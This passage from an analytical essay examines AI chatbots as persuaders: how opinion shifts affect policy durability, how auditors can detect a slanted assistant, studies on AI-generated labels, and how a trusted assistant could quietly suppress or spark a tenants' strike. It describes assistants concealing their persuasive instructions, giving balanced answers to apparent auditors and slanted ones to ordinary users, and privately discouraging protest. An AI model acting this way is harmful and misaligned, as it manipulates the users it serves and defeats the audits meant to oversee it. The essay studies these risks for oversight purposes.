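But if two opposed groups take turns in power, an even split also makes it easy for the opponent to reverse a policy. Suppose either group would pay to move opinion by up to 10 points. The next government could easily overturn a policy with 51% support, but overturning one with 61% support would cost too much. The group in power therefore has a reason to push support above 60%. If AI made it worth paying to move opinion by 30 points, support would have to exceed 80% for the same protection.

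In this model, whether cheaper persuasion divides or unites society depends on where opinion starts and what each shift costs. The model also assumes that opinion stays where the last government left it. But the persuasive effects in experiments mostly faded within months, so a majority that AI had created might disappear before the opponent took office.

### Catching a biased assistant

Grok answers many questions in public posts on the social network X. When it began inserting claims about "white genocide" in May 2025, users could quickly see that others were getting the same answers. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions and started publishing those instructions. A similar change that affected only private conversations might have lasted longer, especially if the chatbot had made the claims only when asked about Africa.

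Auditors who keep giving a chatbot the same prompts, as Velez and colleagues suggest, could catch even a fairly small change in its answers. For example, an assistant that compares two candidates might favor the first in half of its answers until its developer raises that share to 60%. If auditors collect 1,000 answers before the change and 1,000 after, chance will rarely produce a difference of more than 4 or 5 points, so they could spot the 10-point change in an afternoon.

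Auditors have more chances to catch a general lean to the left or right, because it affects answers on many topics. A company that slants only the answers about one obscure tax rule might escape notice if nobody thinks to ask about it. Audits are better at detecting a change than at showing which version was fair, since the new answers might be correcting an old bias.

Some developers might try to cheat audits by having an assistant give balanced answers to accounts that look like an auditor's and slanted ones to long-time users. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. To catch such an assistant, auditors would need volunteers to share their real conversations, which is slower than using test accounts and raises privacy problems.

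A company caught using its assistant to persuade people could lose customers, since even the restrained persuasion in the eight-week experiment made users slightly less willing to keep using the assistant. But the company may care more about a particular law than about losing a few customers. Users are also less able to punish it if every alternative is worse or has the same bias.

### Labels and stated intentions

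Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to ensure people know they are dealing with an AI. This requirement seems to offer little protection against persuasion, though it may be worthwhile for other reasons.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on average. The labels made no clear difference to this increase or to people's willingness to share the message, although most people believed the labels. A difference of up to about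 2 points between the AI label and no label could have gone undetected.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested AI labels in live chatbot conversations with 1,500 people in the UK. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent one. At least 98% of people in every group realised they had talked to an AI, so the label added almost no new information.

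A third group saw the same label and also read the chatbot's instructions to argue for a particular policy and hide that it was doing so. The effect fell to 6.3 points. These participants argued back more, found the campaign's methods less acceptable, and supported stronger penalties for it.

Other evidence on warnings is less encouraging. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers told people that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory. Their belief in it still fell by 9.1 points, which was not clearly less than the fall without a warning. This may not conflict with the more encouraging evidence, because the experiment couldn't rule out that the warning had reduced the effect by as much as 6 points. Learning that a chatbot was told to conceal its aim may also put people off more than learning the aim itself. That might explain why noticing the chatbot's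 aim did so little to protect people in the experiment on basic income.

Laws could require persuaders to disclose their instructions, but a dishonest persuader could publish false ones, so someone would have to check them. People may also stop reading disclosures that they see every day. On the other hand, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required every participant to exchange at least two messages with the chatbot. Outside an experiment, someone who read that a stranger's chatbot was instructed to deceive them might not reply at all.

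### How a source can avoid these problems

A source can fit its message to different people without contradicting itself. It can tell farmers that a trade agreement will help them export grain and tell commuters that it will make cars cheaper. If a farmer and a commuter compare messages, each learns a second reason to support the agreement. A source that gave up contradictory versions would probably lose little persuasive power, since personal data added less than half a point to the effect of a conversation in the largest experiments. But this only works if the reasons are compatible, which they aren't when a politician promises the same piece of land to a farmer and a housing developer.

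A source can also create common knowledge after it has persuaded people privately. The assistant that convinced 80 tenants could suggest that they all meet in the courtyard on Tuesday. Going to a meeting is much less risky than withholding rent, so people may come without knowing how many others will. Once there, they can count for themselves instead of trusting the assistant's figure. But the landlord may also hear about the meeting, and the tenants may decide on something the assistant never intended.

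A source that wants people to do nothing often doesn't need common knowledge. Major riots broke out in 1977 when the Egyptian government tried to raise the price of bread. Chwe describes how the government later made the loaves gradually smaller and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. People could notice that their own loaf had shrunk, but they couldn't be sure how many others had noticed. An assistant could likewise tell each user privately that a protest was unlikely to achieve anything, and those who stayed home wouldn't need to know about one another.

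Even a single private conversation could sometimes keep a crowd from forming. Chwe observes that protests bring together militants who will act with little company, moderates who want many others beside them, and hangers-on who just enjoy a big crowd. Suppose that 10 of 100 tenants will strike whatever happens, 30 will join once they see 10 on strike, and the other 60 will join once they see 40, so all 100 end up on strike. If an assistant talks one of the first 10 out of it, only nine will strike and nobody will follow them.

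The same example works in the other direction. If only nine tenants are ready to start, persuading one more would bring everyone out on strike, because the others can see the strike even without seeing the conversation that began it. In either case, the source would have to know which tenant to talk to. A landlord or an organiser would find that hard to learn, but it might be much easier for an assistant that all 100 tenants confide in.
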